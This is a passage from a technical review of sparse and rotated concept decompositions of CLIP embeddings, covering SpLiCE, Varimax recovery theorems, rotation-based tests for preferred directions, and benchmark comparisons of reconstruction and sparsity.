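Rescaling restores the similarity of near-duplicates. Two identical images that each lose 30% of their energy have an inner product of 0.7 after truncation, and rescaling returns it to 1. But rescaling can also push items apart, which projection alone never does. The vectors (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.64. Dropping the third coordinate makes them perpendicular but leaves the distance between them at 0.85. Rescaling then increases that distance to 1.41. Removing a component that all the images share, such as their average, could push items apart in this way across a whole collection.

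Rescaling an image's embedding doesn't change the order of the classes in zero-shot classification, where CLIP compares one image with the text for each class, because it divides all the class scores by the same number. It can change the order of results when someone searches many images with one text, because each image has its own divisor.

Thresholding also distorts similarities because each item loses different directions. Suppose a second item has the loadings 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the earlier five in reverse order. The inner product of the two sets is 0.43. If each item keeps only its two largest loadings, the items share no concepts and the inner product is 0, although each item still has a cosine of 0.86 to its original.

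### When does a fixed vocabulary cause error?

Zhao and colleagues argue that a word list chosen in advance makes some error unavoidable. Their Theorem 3 assumes that the embeddings are exactly A = Z\*C\*ᵀ, where C\* holds k true concept directions and Z\* the true loadings. The matrix C_W holds the m vectors of the vocabulary. The misalignment δ is the smallest value of ‖C_W P − C\*‖ over all matrices P, or how far the true directions are from anything that weighted sums of words can produce. For any loadings Z, the theorem gives

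‖A − ZC_Wᵀ‖ ≥ σ_k(Z\*) δ,

where σ_k(Z\*) is the k-th singular value of the true loadings.

The best loadings project each embedding onto the span of the words. The remaining error is Z\* times the transpose of the part of C\* outside that span. That part has size δ, and multiplying by Z\* scales it by at least σ_k(Z\*).

Suppose, for instance, that three images have true loadings of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) on "dog" and "beach", and that the vocabulary contains only "dog". Both δ and σ_k(Z\*) are 1, so the error must be at least 1. The actual error is √1.64 = 1.28, because the second image loses all its energy and the third loses 0.64 of its energy.

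However, δ is zero whenever the vocabulary spans the space, since some weighted sum of words then equals each true direction exactly. The theorem then gives only the trivial bound that the error is at least zero. SpLiCE's 15,000 word vectors probably span their 512-dimensional space, because so many different words are unlikely to all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Subtracting their mean, as SpLiCE does, can remove at most one dimension from their span.

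A weaker version of the argument still holds. Words may span a direction but need large weights of opposite sign to reconstruct it. For example, producing (0, 1) from the nearly parallel vectors (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) takes 50 times the first minus 50 times the second. The misalignment is zero, but no sparse, non-negative code with modest weights could represent this sum. Theorem 3 does not measure that difficulty because it allows any loadings.

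The theorem applies to short vocabularies. With 200 bird names, for example, at least 312 of 512 dimensions cannot be reconstructed. It also applies to a learned dictionary with k below d once someone reuses it on new data, because that dictionary is then fixed too.

If δ is zero, SpLiCE's error must come mainly from its limit on the number of words and its ban on negative weights. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (Mondal, Han and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these two causes with a result on positive spanning sets. It shows that vectors which span a space can reach every point with non-negative weights exactly when some combination of them with strictly positive weights equals zero.

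SpLiCE's vocabulary meets this condition if it spans the space. Centring makes the word vectors sum to zero. SpLiCE then rescales each to length one, so Σ ℓ_i c_i = 0, where c_i is the rescaled vector and ℓ_i is its length before rescaling. If an embedding equals Σ a_i c_i with some negative weights a_i, replacing each a_i with a_i + tℓ_i leaves the embedding unchanged, because the added terms sum to zero. A large enough t makes every weight positive.

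That code uses all 15,000 words, but by Carathéodory's theorem, at most 512 of them are needed. Non-negativity alone therefore doesn't reduce fidelity. The main loss comes from using 10 to 30 words instead of several hundred, which fits Bhalla and colleagues' finding that allowing negative weights improves the cosine only marginally. Even when a vocabulary spans the space, a few of its words may not come close to a given point. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the nearest of 15,000 random vectors.

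SpLiCE also introduces a smaller error in how it handles the mean. It subtracts the average image embedding, rescales the result to length one, decomposes it and adds the average back. The rescaling discards the length of the centred vector, so even an exact decomposition doesn't recover the original embedding. For example, if the average and the centred vector are perpendicular and both have length 0.71, the rebuilt embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original.

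### How many concepts fit

A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, because perpendicular vectors are linearly independent. For the smaller CLIP model the limit is 512 concepts, and people can name far more things in photographs. An overcomplete dictionary avoids the limit by using directions that aren't all perpendicular.

The simplest case of an overcomplete dictionary is three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two. If only one concept is present, with strength 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If two are present, their inner products are 0.5 each, which identifies the right concepts but halves their strengths. If all three are present, they cancel, and the embedding is the same as for an image with none of them. An overcomplete dictionary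 can therefore hold extra concepts only if few of them occur together. Its loadings are also no longer unique, so a rule such as sparsity is needed to choose between loadings that rebuild the same embedding.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this effect interference. They read concept i with a probe vector b_i, which gives

ẑ_i = Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j),

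where a_j is the direction of concept j. Any nonzero b_i · a_j with j different from i lets concept j distort the reading of concept i.

Probes can read each concept without interference from the others if the concept directions are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthogonal. For example, if "beach" is (1, 0) and "sea" is (0.8, 0.6), the probe (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "beach" and 0 for "sea". This probe has length 1.67, so it amplifies noise by that factor, whereas probes for orthogonal unit directions need not amplify noise. With more concepts than the number of dimensions d, some interference is unavoidable. The matrix of dot products b_i · a_j between probes b_i and concept directions a_j has rank at most d, so it can't be 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else.

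If small errors are acceptable, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with d. *Representational Capacity* (2026) makes the same point about language models, contrasting a limit of one concept per dimension with nearly perpendicular directions, whose number can grow exponentially. Suppose there are m concepts and at most s are present at once. Garg and colleagues prove that about s² log m dimensions are enough to read all m concepts with fixed probes, whichever ones are present, and that nearly as many are necessary. Methods that search for a sparse code need only about s log(m/s) dimensions.

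Fixed probes matter for CLIP because comparing an image with a text means taking an inner product with a fixed vector. They also matter for sparse autoencoders, whose encoders usually apply one linear map and a threshold. Garg and colleagues show that adding a threshold doesn't substantially raise the limit.

Vompa replaces the worst case with a random one and finds that about s log m dimensions are enough for most inputs. By his formula, 477 dimensions are enough for four simultaneous concepts and 1,193 for ten, given 15,000 random directions, an allowed error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. In a 512-dimensional space with ten concepts present at full strength, I would not expect clean readings, because a normal approximation gives two or three absent concepts with inner products above 0.5. Real concepts are not random directions, and related ones such as "beach" and "sea" overlap more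 than random directions do.

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) compare the two kinds of dictionary by their concept cones. A dictionary's concept cone is the set of all vectors that its directions can produce with non-negative weights. A concept from one dictionary can be recovered from another if it lies in the other's cone. They treat orthogonality as one possible constraint on the dictionary, alongside sparsity and non-negativity.

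The cone of k perpendicular directions covers only one in 2^k of the directions in their span, because each loading could have either sign. For k = 50, that is less than one in a thousand trillion. Zhao and colleagues reach the rest by allowing negative loadings, which is equivalent to adding the opposite of every direction to the dictionary. A full set of d concepts then becomes 2d one-way directions, half of which are opposites such as "not tiger". According to a classical result that Mondal and colleagues cite, a set of one-way directions that reaches the whole space with no redundant members has between d + 1 and 2d of them, so this is the largest such set. An overcomplete vocabulary can instead reach the whole space by adding words that each have their own meaning.

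But a wide cone doesn't show that the concepts are good. Rocchi and colleagues measured how much of the energy of human-labelled concept directions could be reconstructed by the cones of sparse autoencoders. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, a trained autoencoder's cone covered 1% of that energy, while the cone of an untrained, random one covered 91%. Yet the trained autoencoder predicted which labelled concepts were present far better, explaining 76% of the variance, compared with 20% for the random one.

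An orthogonal dictionary has unique loadings, their squares sum to the squared length of the embedding, and the best sparse code can be found just by sorting them by size. An overcomplete dictionary makes sense if the data contain more than d concepts that rarely occur together, or concepts that overlap. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, give some reason to doubt how much of the extra capacity gets used. They trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 concepts on embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, and 512 of the concepts carried about 99% of the total loading. A rare concept can still be essential for the few images that contain it, but the concepts outside the top 512 were much less reproducible. Between training runs, matched directions had an average similarity of 0.92 among the top 512,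 but only 0.16 across the whole dictionary.

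## When the rotation finds real structure: recovery theorems and tests against noise

Every rotation reconstructs the embeddings equally well, so a good fit is no evidence for the Varimax axes. A recovery theorem could support them by showing that the rotation returns the directions that generated the data, provided the data arose in a certain way. A statistical test could also support them by showing that a given set of embeddings has preferred directions.

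### Why normal data have no preferred axes

Suppose each image has two loadings, x and y, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the images is a round cloud. If we rotate the axes by any angle, the new loadings are also independent and standard normal, so no method can recover the original axes, however many images there are. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) describes this as the basic indeterminacy of classical factor analysis, and it is the formal version of the statisticians' objection to Thurstone.

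Rohe and Zeng answer the objection with a theorem that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used in 1860: the normal distribution is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. If the loadings are independent but heavy-tailed, the cloud of points has streaks along the axes, because two large loadings rarely occur in the same image. These are the "radial streaks" in Thurstone's plots.

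Heavy tails are not enough to identify the axes unless the loadings are also independent. Suppose the loadings are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for half the images and 2 for the other half. The kurtosis is then 4.1 along every direction, but the cloud is round, so it has no axes to find. The loadings aren't independent because an image with one large loading is more likely to belong to the second half, which makes its other loading more likely to be large too.

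### What Rohe and Zeng proved

Their model says that the data matrix equals ZBYᵀ on average, where B is the k by k matrix that links loadings to directions. They assume that

- the rows of Z are independent draws from one distribution,
- the k loadings within a row are independent of one another,
- every loading has a variance of 1, and
- every loading has a kurtosis above 3.

Their Theorem 3.1 shows that the rotation maximising the expected Varimax objective then recovers the centred columns of Z, up to order and sign.

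A short calculation shows where the kurtosis comes in. Suppose all k loadings have mean 0, variance 1 and kurtosis κ, and take a new axis that mixes them with weights a₁, …, a_k, whose squares add up to 1. The mean fourth power along that axis is

3 + (κ − 3) Σ_j a_j⁴.

With κ = 9, the formula gives 9 for an axis along a single concept and 6 for an axis halfway between two. Varimax favours large fourth powers, so it selects the single concepts. With κ = 3, the formula gives 3 for every axis. With κ below 3, the order reverses and Varimax selects the most even blends.

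Sparse loadings usually have heavy tails. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. A concept that is either present, with probability p, or absent has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which exceeds 3 when the concept occurs in fewer than 21% of the images or in more than 79%. A concept found in 1% of the images has a kurtosis of 98, while one found in 30% has a kurtosis of 1.8. A rare concept such as "butterfly" easily exceeds 3, but one as common as "outdoors" may not.

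These results concern expected values, as if one had unlimited data. For finite, noisy data, Rohe and Zeng's Theorem 4.1 shows that the error in every row of the estimated loadings shrinks to zero as the matrix grows. It assumes that the noise is independent in every entry and that the numbers of rows and columns grow at the same rate. CLIP embeddings don't meet the second assumption, because they have a fixed 512 or 768 columns however many images one collects. The theorem also requires a measure of signal, n times the average entry, to grow faster than (log n)^11.1, where n is the number of rows. At 50,000 rows, (log n)^11.1 is about 300 billion, so the theorem describes behaviour in the limit and doesn't give a usable sample size.

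### Theorem 2, and what the SVD has already done

Zhao and colleagues adapt the result to A = ZYᵀ, without the middle matrix B. Rohe and Zeng can set every variance to 1 without loss of generality because B absorbs any difference in scale. Without B, the dictionary would have to absorb the scale, and its columns would no longer have length one. Zhao and colleagues therefore drop the equal-variance assumption and keep the other three. Their Theorem 2 states that the rotation that maximises the expected Varimax objective still returns the true concepts, up to order and sign.

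The proof uses loadings with their means removed, but the published algorithm doesn't subtract the mean. This difference matters for CLIP because, according to *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, its image and text embeddings form separate ellipsoid shells, each shifted away from the origin.

Subtracting the mean exposes a different problem. If the loadings are independent and centred, ZᵀZ/n approaches a diagonal matrix Σ that holds their variances, and so

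AᵀA/n → YΣYᵀ.

The columns of Y are orthonormal, so they are the eigenvectors of this matrix. If all the variances are different, the SVD finds exactly these eigenvectors, so its directions are already the concept directions. Theorem 2 is correct, but the Varimax step it guarantees is unnecessary in this case.

The same thing is visible in the objective that Zhao and colleagues derive in their proof. With many images and a rotation O away from the true axes, its expected value is

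Σ_ℓ Σ_j (κ_j − 3) σ_j⁴ O_jℓ⁴ + 2 Σ_ℓ s_ℓ²,

where σ_j² and κ_j are the variance and kurtosis of concept j, and s_ℓ is the variance along the rotated axis ℓ. The first term is large when the axes have heavy tails. The second is large when the axes have very unequal variances, which is also what the SVD axes achieve. For normal loadings the first term is zero, and Varimax simply keeps the SVD axes. For two concepts with strengths of 2 and 1 and equal kurtosis, any kurtosis above 1.9 is enough. The requirement of a kurtosis above 3 is only decisive when variances are equal.

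*σ-PCA* (2023) gives the general rule that differences in variance determine the rotation unless two variances are equal. If they are equal, independence still determines the rotation unless two or more of the components are normally distributed. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026), which deals with factor models for data such as language-model test results, accordingly offers both ordered eigenvectors and Varimax as ways to fix the rotation.

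On CLIP, however, Zhao and colleagues find that the rotation changes the directions considerably, which it would not do if the assumptions held exactly and the variances were well separated. The theorem therefore can't fully explain why the rotation helps.

Near-ties between variances could be part of the explanation. With 50,000 images and two independent concepts whose observed variances differ by 5%, chance correlation between the loadings typically turns the SVD axes by about 5 degrees. If the variances differ by 1%, the turn is typically about 20 degrees. With 50 or more directions, some neighbouring variances may well be this close. *σ-PCA* notes that an SVD program can return the same blended axes every time it runs on the same data. Getting the same answer twice therefore doesn't show that the axes are right.

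Rohe and Zeng's middle matrix B also allows the concept directions to overlap. If we fold B into the dictionary, the directions become the columns of YBᵀ, which need not be perpendicular. Suppose two independent, equally strong concepts have directions with a positive cosine ρ. The SVD returns the sum and difference of those directions, even with unlimited data. Rohe and Zeng instead rotate U, which in this example is a rotated copy of the true loadings up to a common scale, so Varimax recovers the loadings whenever their kurtosis is above 3.

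Zhao and colleagues rotate UD, in which the "sum" axis is stronger than the "difference" axis. The second term of the objective then favours leaving both where they are. In this two-concept case, Varimax moves them to the perpendicular pair nearest the concepts only if

κ > 3 + 4ρ² / (1 − 2ρ²).

The kurtosis threshold is 5 for a cosine of 0.5 and 8.1 for 0.6. At cosines of 0.71 and above, no kurtosis is high enough. If "beach" and "sea" have a cosine of 0.8, as in the earlier example, the method returns something like "seaside" and "beach rather than sea".

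### Are "dog" and "grass" independent?

In most photograph collections, dogs appear on grass more often than other subjects do, so the concepts "dog" and "grass" are correlated. The survey *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that factor models typically assume uncorrelated factors, and that work on correlated ones has only recently begun.

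Varimax can separate two concepts that occur together more often than chance, but only up to a point. Suppose "dog" and "grass" have perpendicular directions and equal strength, and each is present in 10% of the images. If they were independent, 10% of the dog images would also contain grass. Once that share rises above 10%, the SVD returns the blends "dog and grass" and "dog rather than grass". Varimax on the centred loadings still separates the two concepts until the share reaches about 32%. At 50%, the Varimax objective is higher on the blended axes (0.147) than on the concept axes (0.115), so Varimax selects the blends.

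Varimax thus tolerates more correlation than the theorem covers, and in this range it improves on the SVD. But it merges strongly associated concepts. Zhao and colleagues' experiments include such a case, the Waterbirds data set, in which bird type is correlated with a background of water or land.

ImageNet has the opposite kind of dependence. Each photograph has one class label, so one labelled butterfly cannot also be labelled screw. Rohe and Zeng show that such data violate their independence assumption. They prove separately that Varimax recovers the groups in networks where each member belongs to exactly one group, if one does *not* subtract the mean. The columns that record group membership start out perpendicular, and centring makes them correlated. For k equally common groups the correlation is −1/(k − 1), so the effect is small when there are many groups (−0.02 for 50). For CLIP,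 the embeddings' shift away from the origin is probably the larger problem, so centring still seems better.

The fixed length of CLIP embeddings also conflicts with independence between loadings. With a full dictionary of d directions, the squared loadings of every image add up to 1, so their sum has zero variance. If the loadings were independent, the variances of the squared loadings would also have to add up to zero, so each squared loading would be the same in all images. No concept could then be strong in one image and absent from another. Keeping only k directions loosens this constraint, because the sum of the squared loadings then varies between images.

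### How many images the rotation needs

Even if every assumption holds, Varimax needs enough images to estimate the rotation. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, studied an idealised case without noise, in which an unknown rotation has mixed k independent, standardised, heavy-tailed factors. They prove that Varimax recovers the rotation if n is large compared with both

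k log n / (κ − 3)² and k² log² n / (κ − 3),

and that it fails, with a probability approaching 1, if n is larger than k but below some constant times k².

The failure is a form of overfitting. Each image's k loadings have a total squared size of about k. In k dimensions, some rotation puts a large part of that total on a single axis for each of about k/2 images. Each of those images then adds a term of order k² to the sum of fourth powers, so together they add order k³. The true axes give a sum only about (κ − 3)nk larger than an arbitrary rotation does. If n is much smaller than k², the overfitted rotation therefore has the larger sum.

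The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, well above k² for k = 50 (2,500) but well below it for k = 500 (250,000). Waterbirds, which Zhao and colleagues also factorise with k = 50, has 4,795 images, only about twice k². These comparisons are rough because the theorem doesn't give the constants, but they suggest that raising k to improve the fit can make the axes unreliable, even though the fit never gets worse.

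The sufficient number of images also grows without limit as the tails get thinner and the kurtosis approaches 3, although Han and Zhang say it is unclear whether Varimax needs that many. Their theorem assumes a bounded kurtosis, so it is of little use for very rare concepts, whose kurtosis can be in the hundreds.

Most of these guarantees describe the best possible rotation, which a program may not find. Bing and colleagues emphasise this limitation of Rohe and Zeng's theorem, and show that an algorithm can stop at a flat spot that blends two or more factors equally, such as a direction that is half "dog" and half "car". Their procedure, which finds one axis at a time, avoids these blends if its starting direction is clearly closer to one factor than to any other.

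They also bound the error when the data is noisy. One part of the bound covers the sampling error of the principal components, and the other covers how unevenly the noise is spread over them. Even noise that is equally strong in every direction of the original space becomes uneven, because rescaling the components to equal strength magnifies the noise most in the weakest ones. When the signal is moderately strong or strong compared with the noise, the procedure estimates the factor directions about as accurately as any method could. When the signal is weak, it needs corrections that use knowledge of the noise. For CLIP, there is most reason to doubt the later and weaker concepts.

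*On varimax asymptotics in network models and spectral methods for dimensionality reduction* (Cape, 2024) proves a result about individual rotated loadings for networks in which each member belongs to one group and the members' groups determine the chance of each connection. In large networks, the error in a member's rotated coordinates approximately follows a normal distribution, and the paper gives a formula for its covariance. An analyst could use this formula to draw a confidence region around a single member's coordinates. The proof relies on tables of zeros and ones whose entries are independent once the groups are known, so applying the formula to an image's CLIP loadings would require a new proof.

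### Comparing embeddings with randomly rotated copies

Zhao and colleagues' test asks whether the embeddings have preferred directions, without assuming independent concepts. It works on U, the matrix of items' coordinates from the SVD:

1. Compute the SVD of the scaled embeddings and drop the first column of U, which mostly reflects the mean.
2. Calculate two statistics. One is the average size of the columns' excess kurtosis, ignoring its sign. The other is the highest Varimax value that any rotation of U can reach.
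3. Multiply each row of U by its own random rotation matrix and calculate both statistics again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of rotated copies with a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

Rotating each row separately removes any direction that the items share but keeps each row's length. The copies therefore reproduce heavy tails that come only from differences in length, so the test would not classify the earlier round cloud with two standard deviations as structure. Rotating all the rows together would not change the Varimax statistic, because it is already maximised over rotations.

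Using U also prevents a false alarm, because its columns all have the same energy. If the embeddings merely varied more in some directions than in others, the raw cloud would be an ellipse and look different after a rotation. But the decomposition rotates UD, not U, so the test can detect axes that the decomposition does not return, such as those for the overlapping "beach" and "sea" above.

Zhao and colleagues used two sets of noise as controls. The first was 10,000 random vectors drawn from a normal distribution. For the second, they made 10,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, with every colour value drawn at random, and passed them through CLIP.

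| Data | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, Varimax |
|---|---|---|
| White-noise embeddings | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| White-noise images passed through CLIP | 0.62 | 0.81 |

None of these is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But for the ImageNet validation images, both observed statistics lie clearly outside the range of the rotated copies. Scatter plots of two rotated components also show this difference, with the noise images forming a round cloud and the ImageNet images forming streaks.

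The September 2025 manuscript is inconsistent about which model produced these results. The main text names ViT-L/14, the CLIP model with 768 dimensions. The appendix that describes the experiment names ViT-B/32 and gives the noise embeddings 512 dimensions, but the caption for the results at different values of k again gives ViT-L/14 and 768. The contrast between ImageNet and noise probably does not depend on the model, but anyone trying to reproduce the exact p-values would need to know which one was used.

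Zhao and colleagues also derive a normal approximation for the kurtosis statistic under pure noise, which would make the random rotations unnecessary. Their variance for one column's kurtosis, 33/n, appears to be a mistake. The standard result is 24/n, and their own calculation gives the same value if the square of the mean is written as 9n²/(n + 2)² instead of 9n(n − 1)/(n + 2)². The approximation also leaves out the absolute values in the statistic. The reported p-values are unaffected because they come from the rotated copies.

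As the number of directions k increased, the p-values for the white-noise images rose, while those for the white-noise embeddings moved around 0.5 with no clear pattern. Zhao and colleagues had expected a rise because adding columns adds noise and makes structure harder to detect. That explanation requires the noise images to have some structure; otherwise, their p-values should show no systematic trend, like those for the white-noise embeddings. CLIP may therefore impose weak preferred directions even on noise, too weak for the test to detect at the values of k behind the reported p-values. A p-value of 0.62 gives no evidence of structure, but it does not establish the manuscript's claim that random noise "contains no meaningful structure".

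The noise images are also a fairly weak control. They all look alike, so they probably occupy a small part of the embedding space, and their embeddings would not show directions that the encoder imposes only on photographs. Passing real photographs through an untrained encoder would be a harder test of whether the preferred directions come from what CLIP has learned.

### What a rejection does and does not establish

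The ImageNet result is good evidence that CLIP's image embeddings have preferred directions, beyond what differences in strength between directions and in length between images would explain. This rules out the round cloud, for which any choice of axes would be arbitrary. But both statistics summarise all k columns together, so a few strongly heavy-tailed columns can make the test reject even if the rest are noise.

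A single corrupted image can make the test reject. Suppose there are 10,000 images and 50 columns. In one column, all the energy comes from a corrupted image, and the other 49 are normally distributed. The first column has a kurtosis of about 10,000, which raises the average over the columns to about 200. In the rotated copies, the corrupted image's energy spreads over all 50 columns, and the average is only about 12. The test would reject decisively, although 49 of the 50 original columns contain no structure. Rohe and Zeng had a milder version of this problem with their *New York Times* data, and removed 12 of the first 50 components because a few articles dominated them.

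The test can also detect structure that Varimax cannot find. Zhao and colleagues illustrate preferred directions with two equally common groups of embeddings, centred on opposite sides of the origin, with normal scatter around each. Along the line between the groups the kurtosis is 2.5. The kurtosis statistic ignores whether kurtosis is above or below the normal value of 3, so with enough data it would detect this structure. But the Varimax objective on UD cannot locate the line. If the centres lie a distance m from the origin, an axis whose component along the line is u contributes 4m²u² + 2 to the objective. The values of u² add up to 1 over any set of perpendicular axes whose span includes the line, so every rotation gets the same score.

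A preferred direction also doesn't have to be a human concept. A watermark in 1% of the images has the same kurtosis as a butterfly in 1% of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not explicitly handle structured noise, which is noise with its own directions. Borders, compression artefacts and near-duplicate photographs could produce it. Comparing with randomly rotated copies can't separate this noise from content, because the rotation destroys the structure of both.

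Thurstone's pairwise plots at least make it possible to check each axis individually. He trusted a pair only if most points lay near the origin or along two streaks, with few in between. Fifty concepts require 1,225 plots, but a program could score them. A direction without a streak would be a poor candidate for a concept, even if the test rejects the null hypothesis for the whole collection. If a direction has a streak, someone still has to look at the images that form it.

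## Measurements of reconstruction and sparsity on real embeddings

CLIP's image embeddings have preferred directions, but describing an embedding with only a few of them may still lose most of it. The loss depends on how quickly the singular values fall and on how many loadings each image's energy is spread across. Both have to be measured on real embeddings.

### What SpLiCE gives up for readable words

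Bhalla and colleagues built the vocabulary for SpLiCE (2024) from the captions of LAION-400m, a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They removed terms with near-duplicate embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.9) and two-word phrases whose CLIP embeddings were close to the average of their words' embeddings. They kept the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases from the rest.

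The method centres the embeddings because the modality gap makes a non-negative sum of raw word vectors fit an image badly. The image average comes from MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions. In most experiments, the lasso selected 5 to 20 words per image.

Such a code exists if each image contains few concepts, CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores incidental details such as lighting, the embedding is a linear function of the concepts, and the image and text encoders give the same vector for the same concepts. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that these conditions hold exactly, but they tested linearity. They pasted two ImageNet pictures into opposite corners of a blank image and fitted its embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. The weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, so the two pictures contributed about equally. The cosine between the weighted sum and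 the actual embedding was 0.76, compared with 0.88 when the test used two captions joined together. At a cosine of 0.76, the sum misses 42% of the embedding's squared length, so CLIP is only roughly linear even in this simple case.

To measure fidelity, Bhalla and colleagues compared the word list with 15,000 random directions and with 15,000 directions learned for the purpose. The words were often no better than the random directions on cosine similarity to the original embedding, but they did much better than either alternative on zero-shot classification. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the words capture the meaning of an image and that the missing part is non-semantic "noise".

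The accuracy results don't show that the reconstruction loses only noise. CLIP chooses between two classes by the sign of x · (t₁ − t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the embeddings of the class texts, so any error perpendicular to t₁ − t₂ leaves the choice unchanged. For the 100 classes of CIFAR100, a standard dataset of small images, the differences between class text embeddings span at most 99 of the 512 dimensions. An embedding could lose everything in the other 413 and still get the same label. Some of the lost information might be noise, but some might describe the number of animals or the setting, which the class names don't mention. The test also favours a dictionary of text vectors, because the classes are text vectors too.

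Within those limits, the word codes keep most of CLIP's accuracy. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10 and fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. With 512 nonzero weights, SpLiCE matched CLIP's 55.2% accuracy on ImageNet, but a code that long is no shorter than the embedding.

Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the original embeddings and tested them on the rebuilt ones. On CIFAR100, accuracy was 96% with three words and 97% with the full embedding. On MIT States, a data set of objects in different conditions, accuracy was 88.3% with four words, seven words and the full 512-coordinate embedding. The MIT States test is therefore too insensitive to show how much information the words leave out.

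The word list did less well on ImageNet because many of the classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. This is a reasonable fix when the classes are known in advance. It also gives the dictionary a direction for each possible answer.

### Shared directions and chosen words

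Zhao and colleagues factorised ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 embeddings of the ImageNet validation images with increasing numbers of concepts, k, and plotted the average cosine between the original and rebuilt embeddings. The cosine rose with k in both models. It was lower for ViT-L/14 at every k, which is unsurprising since 50 directions are 9.8% of ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions but 6.5% of ViT-L/14's 768. At comparable numbers of concepts, the cosine was far higher than that of SpLiCE, their baseline.

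Unrotated SVD would give the same curves, because the rotation doesn't affect the fit. Zhao and colleagues call the experiment an analysis of the "sparsity-performance trade-off", but its horizontal axis shows the number of directions in the dictionary. In a summary table, they credit their method with both sparsity and fidelity, but they don't report a Hoyer index, energy share or any other measure of how sparse the loadings are.

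Using the same number of concepts also doesn't make the comparison equal, because the SVD uses the same k directions for every image, while SpLiCE chooses its words separately for each one. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose even ten words from SpLiCE's vocabulary.

With the same number of nonzero loadings per image, SpLiCE therefore has much more freedom than the SVD, yet it reconstructs the embeddings less accurately. This strengthens the fidelity result but doesn't make the SVD description easier to read. Twenty shared directions can't include a separate one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Several hundred directions come closer to one per class, but then each image has several hundred nonzero loadings, too many for a person to read.

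Part of the cosine also comes from what all images have in common. Bhalla and colleagues found that the average cosine between two MSCOCO images is about 0.3. For unit vectors, this average equals the squared length of the mean embedding, so the mean has an average cosine of about √0.3, or 0.55, with the images. A method that returned the mean for every image would score about 0.55, even though its output would not distinguish one image from another.

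SpLiCE adds the mean back without counting it as a word. Zhao and colleagues' Algorithm 2 never subtracts the mean, so its first direction largely absorbs it. If the mean holds 30% of the energy, including it turns a centred cosine of c into roughly 0.3 + 0.7c, so a rather poor 0.5 becomes about 0.65. Cosines from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat the mean the same way.

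### The SCoCCA benchmark

In March 2026, Gordon and colleagues published a wider comparison along with their own method, SCoCCA, which searches for directions that images and texts share and then computes sparse loadings with a lasso. They used 500 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and repeated the comparison on ViT-B/32.

They ran SpLiCE with its official code and implemented the other methods themselves. For Varimax, they subtract the mean, compute the truncated SVD and rotate. Their description has no row and column scaling. The comparison also includes three other methods:

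- TCAV trains a linear classifier for each class to separate its images from random ones, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary as the concept.
- K-means replaces each image with the centre of its cluster.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) adds a constant to make every coordinate non-negative, and then splits the result into non-negative parts.

The supplement gives the number of directions as k = 500, which the main table omits. That number is consistent with SCoCCA's design, which matches each direction to exactly one of the 500 classes.

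| Method, on ViT-L/14 | Cosine | Relative error | Hoyer index | Energy in top ten | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoCCA | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 30% | 0.74 |
| Varimax | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 33% | 0.65 |
| K-means | 0.84 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.53 |
| NMF | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 8% | 0.12 |
| SpLiCE | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 89% | 0.48 |
| TCAV | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 21% | 0.62 |
| Unmodified CLIP | – | – | – | – | 0.75 |

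Taken at face value, the table shows that Varimax keeps much more of the embedding than SpLiCE, but SpLiCE concentrates its description in far fewer loadings. SCoCCA reconstructs best and almost matches CLIP's accuracy, but it is no sparser than Varimax.

SCoCCA's descriptions are also long. When Gordon and colleagues varied the lasso penalty, accuracy was highest with about half of the weights at zero, which leaves roughly 250 concepts per image. Accuracy also rose steadily with k, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

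### How sparse is a Hoyer index of 0.38?

Varimax's loadings are much sparser than normal noise. Their Hoyer index is 0.38, and the ten largest hold 33% of the energy. For normal noise with 500 loadings, the figures are about 0.21 and 14%.

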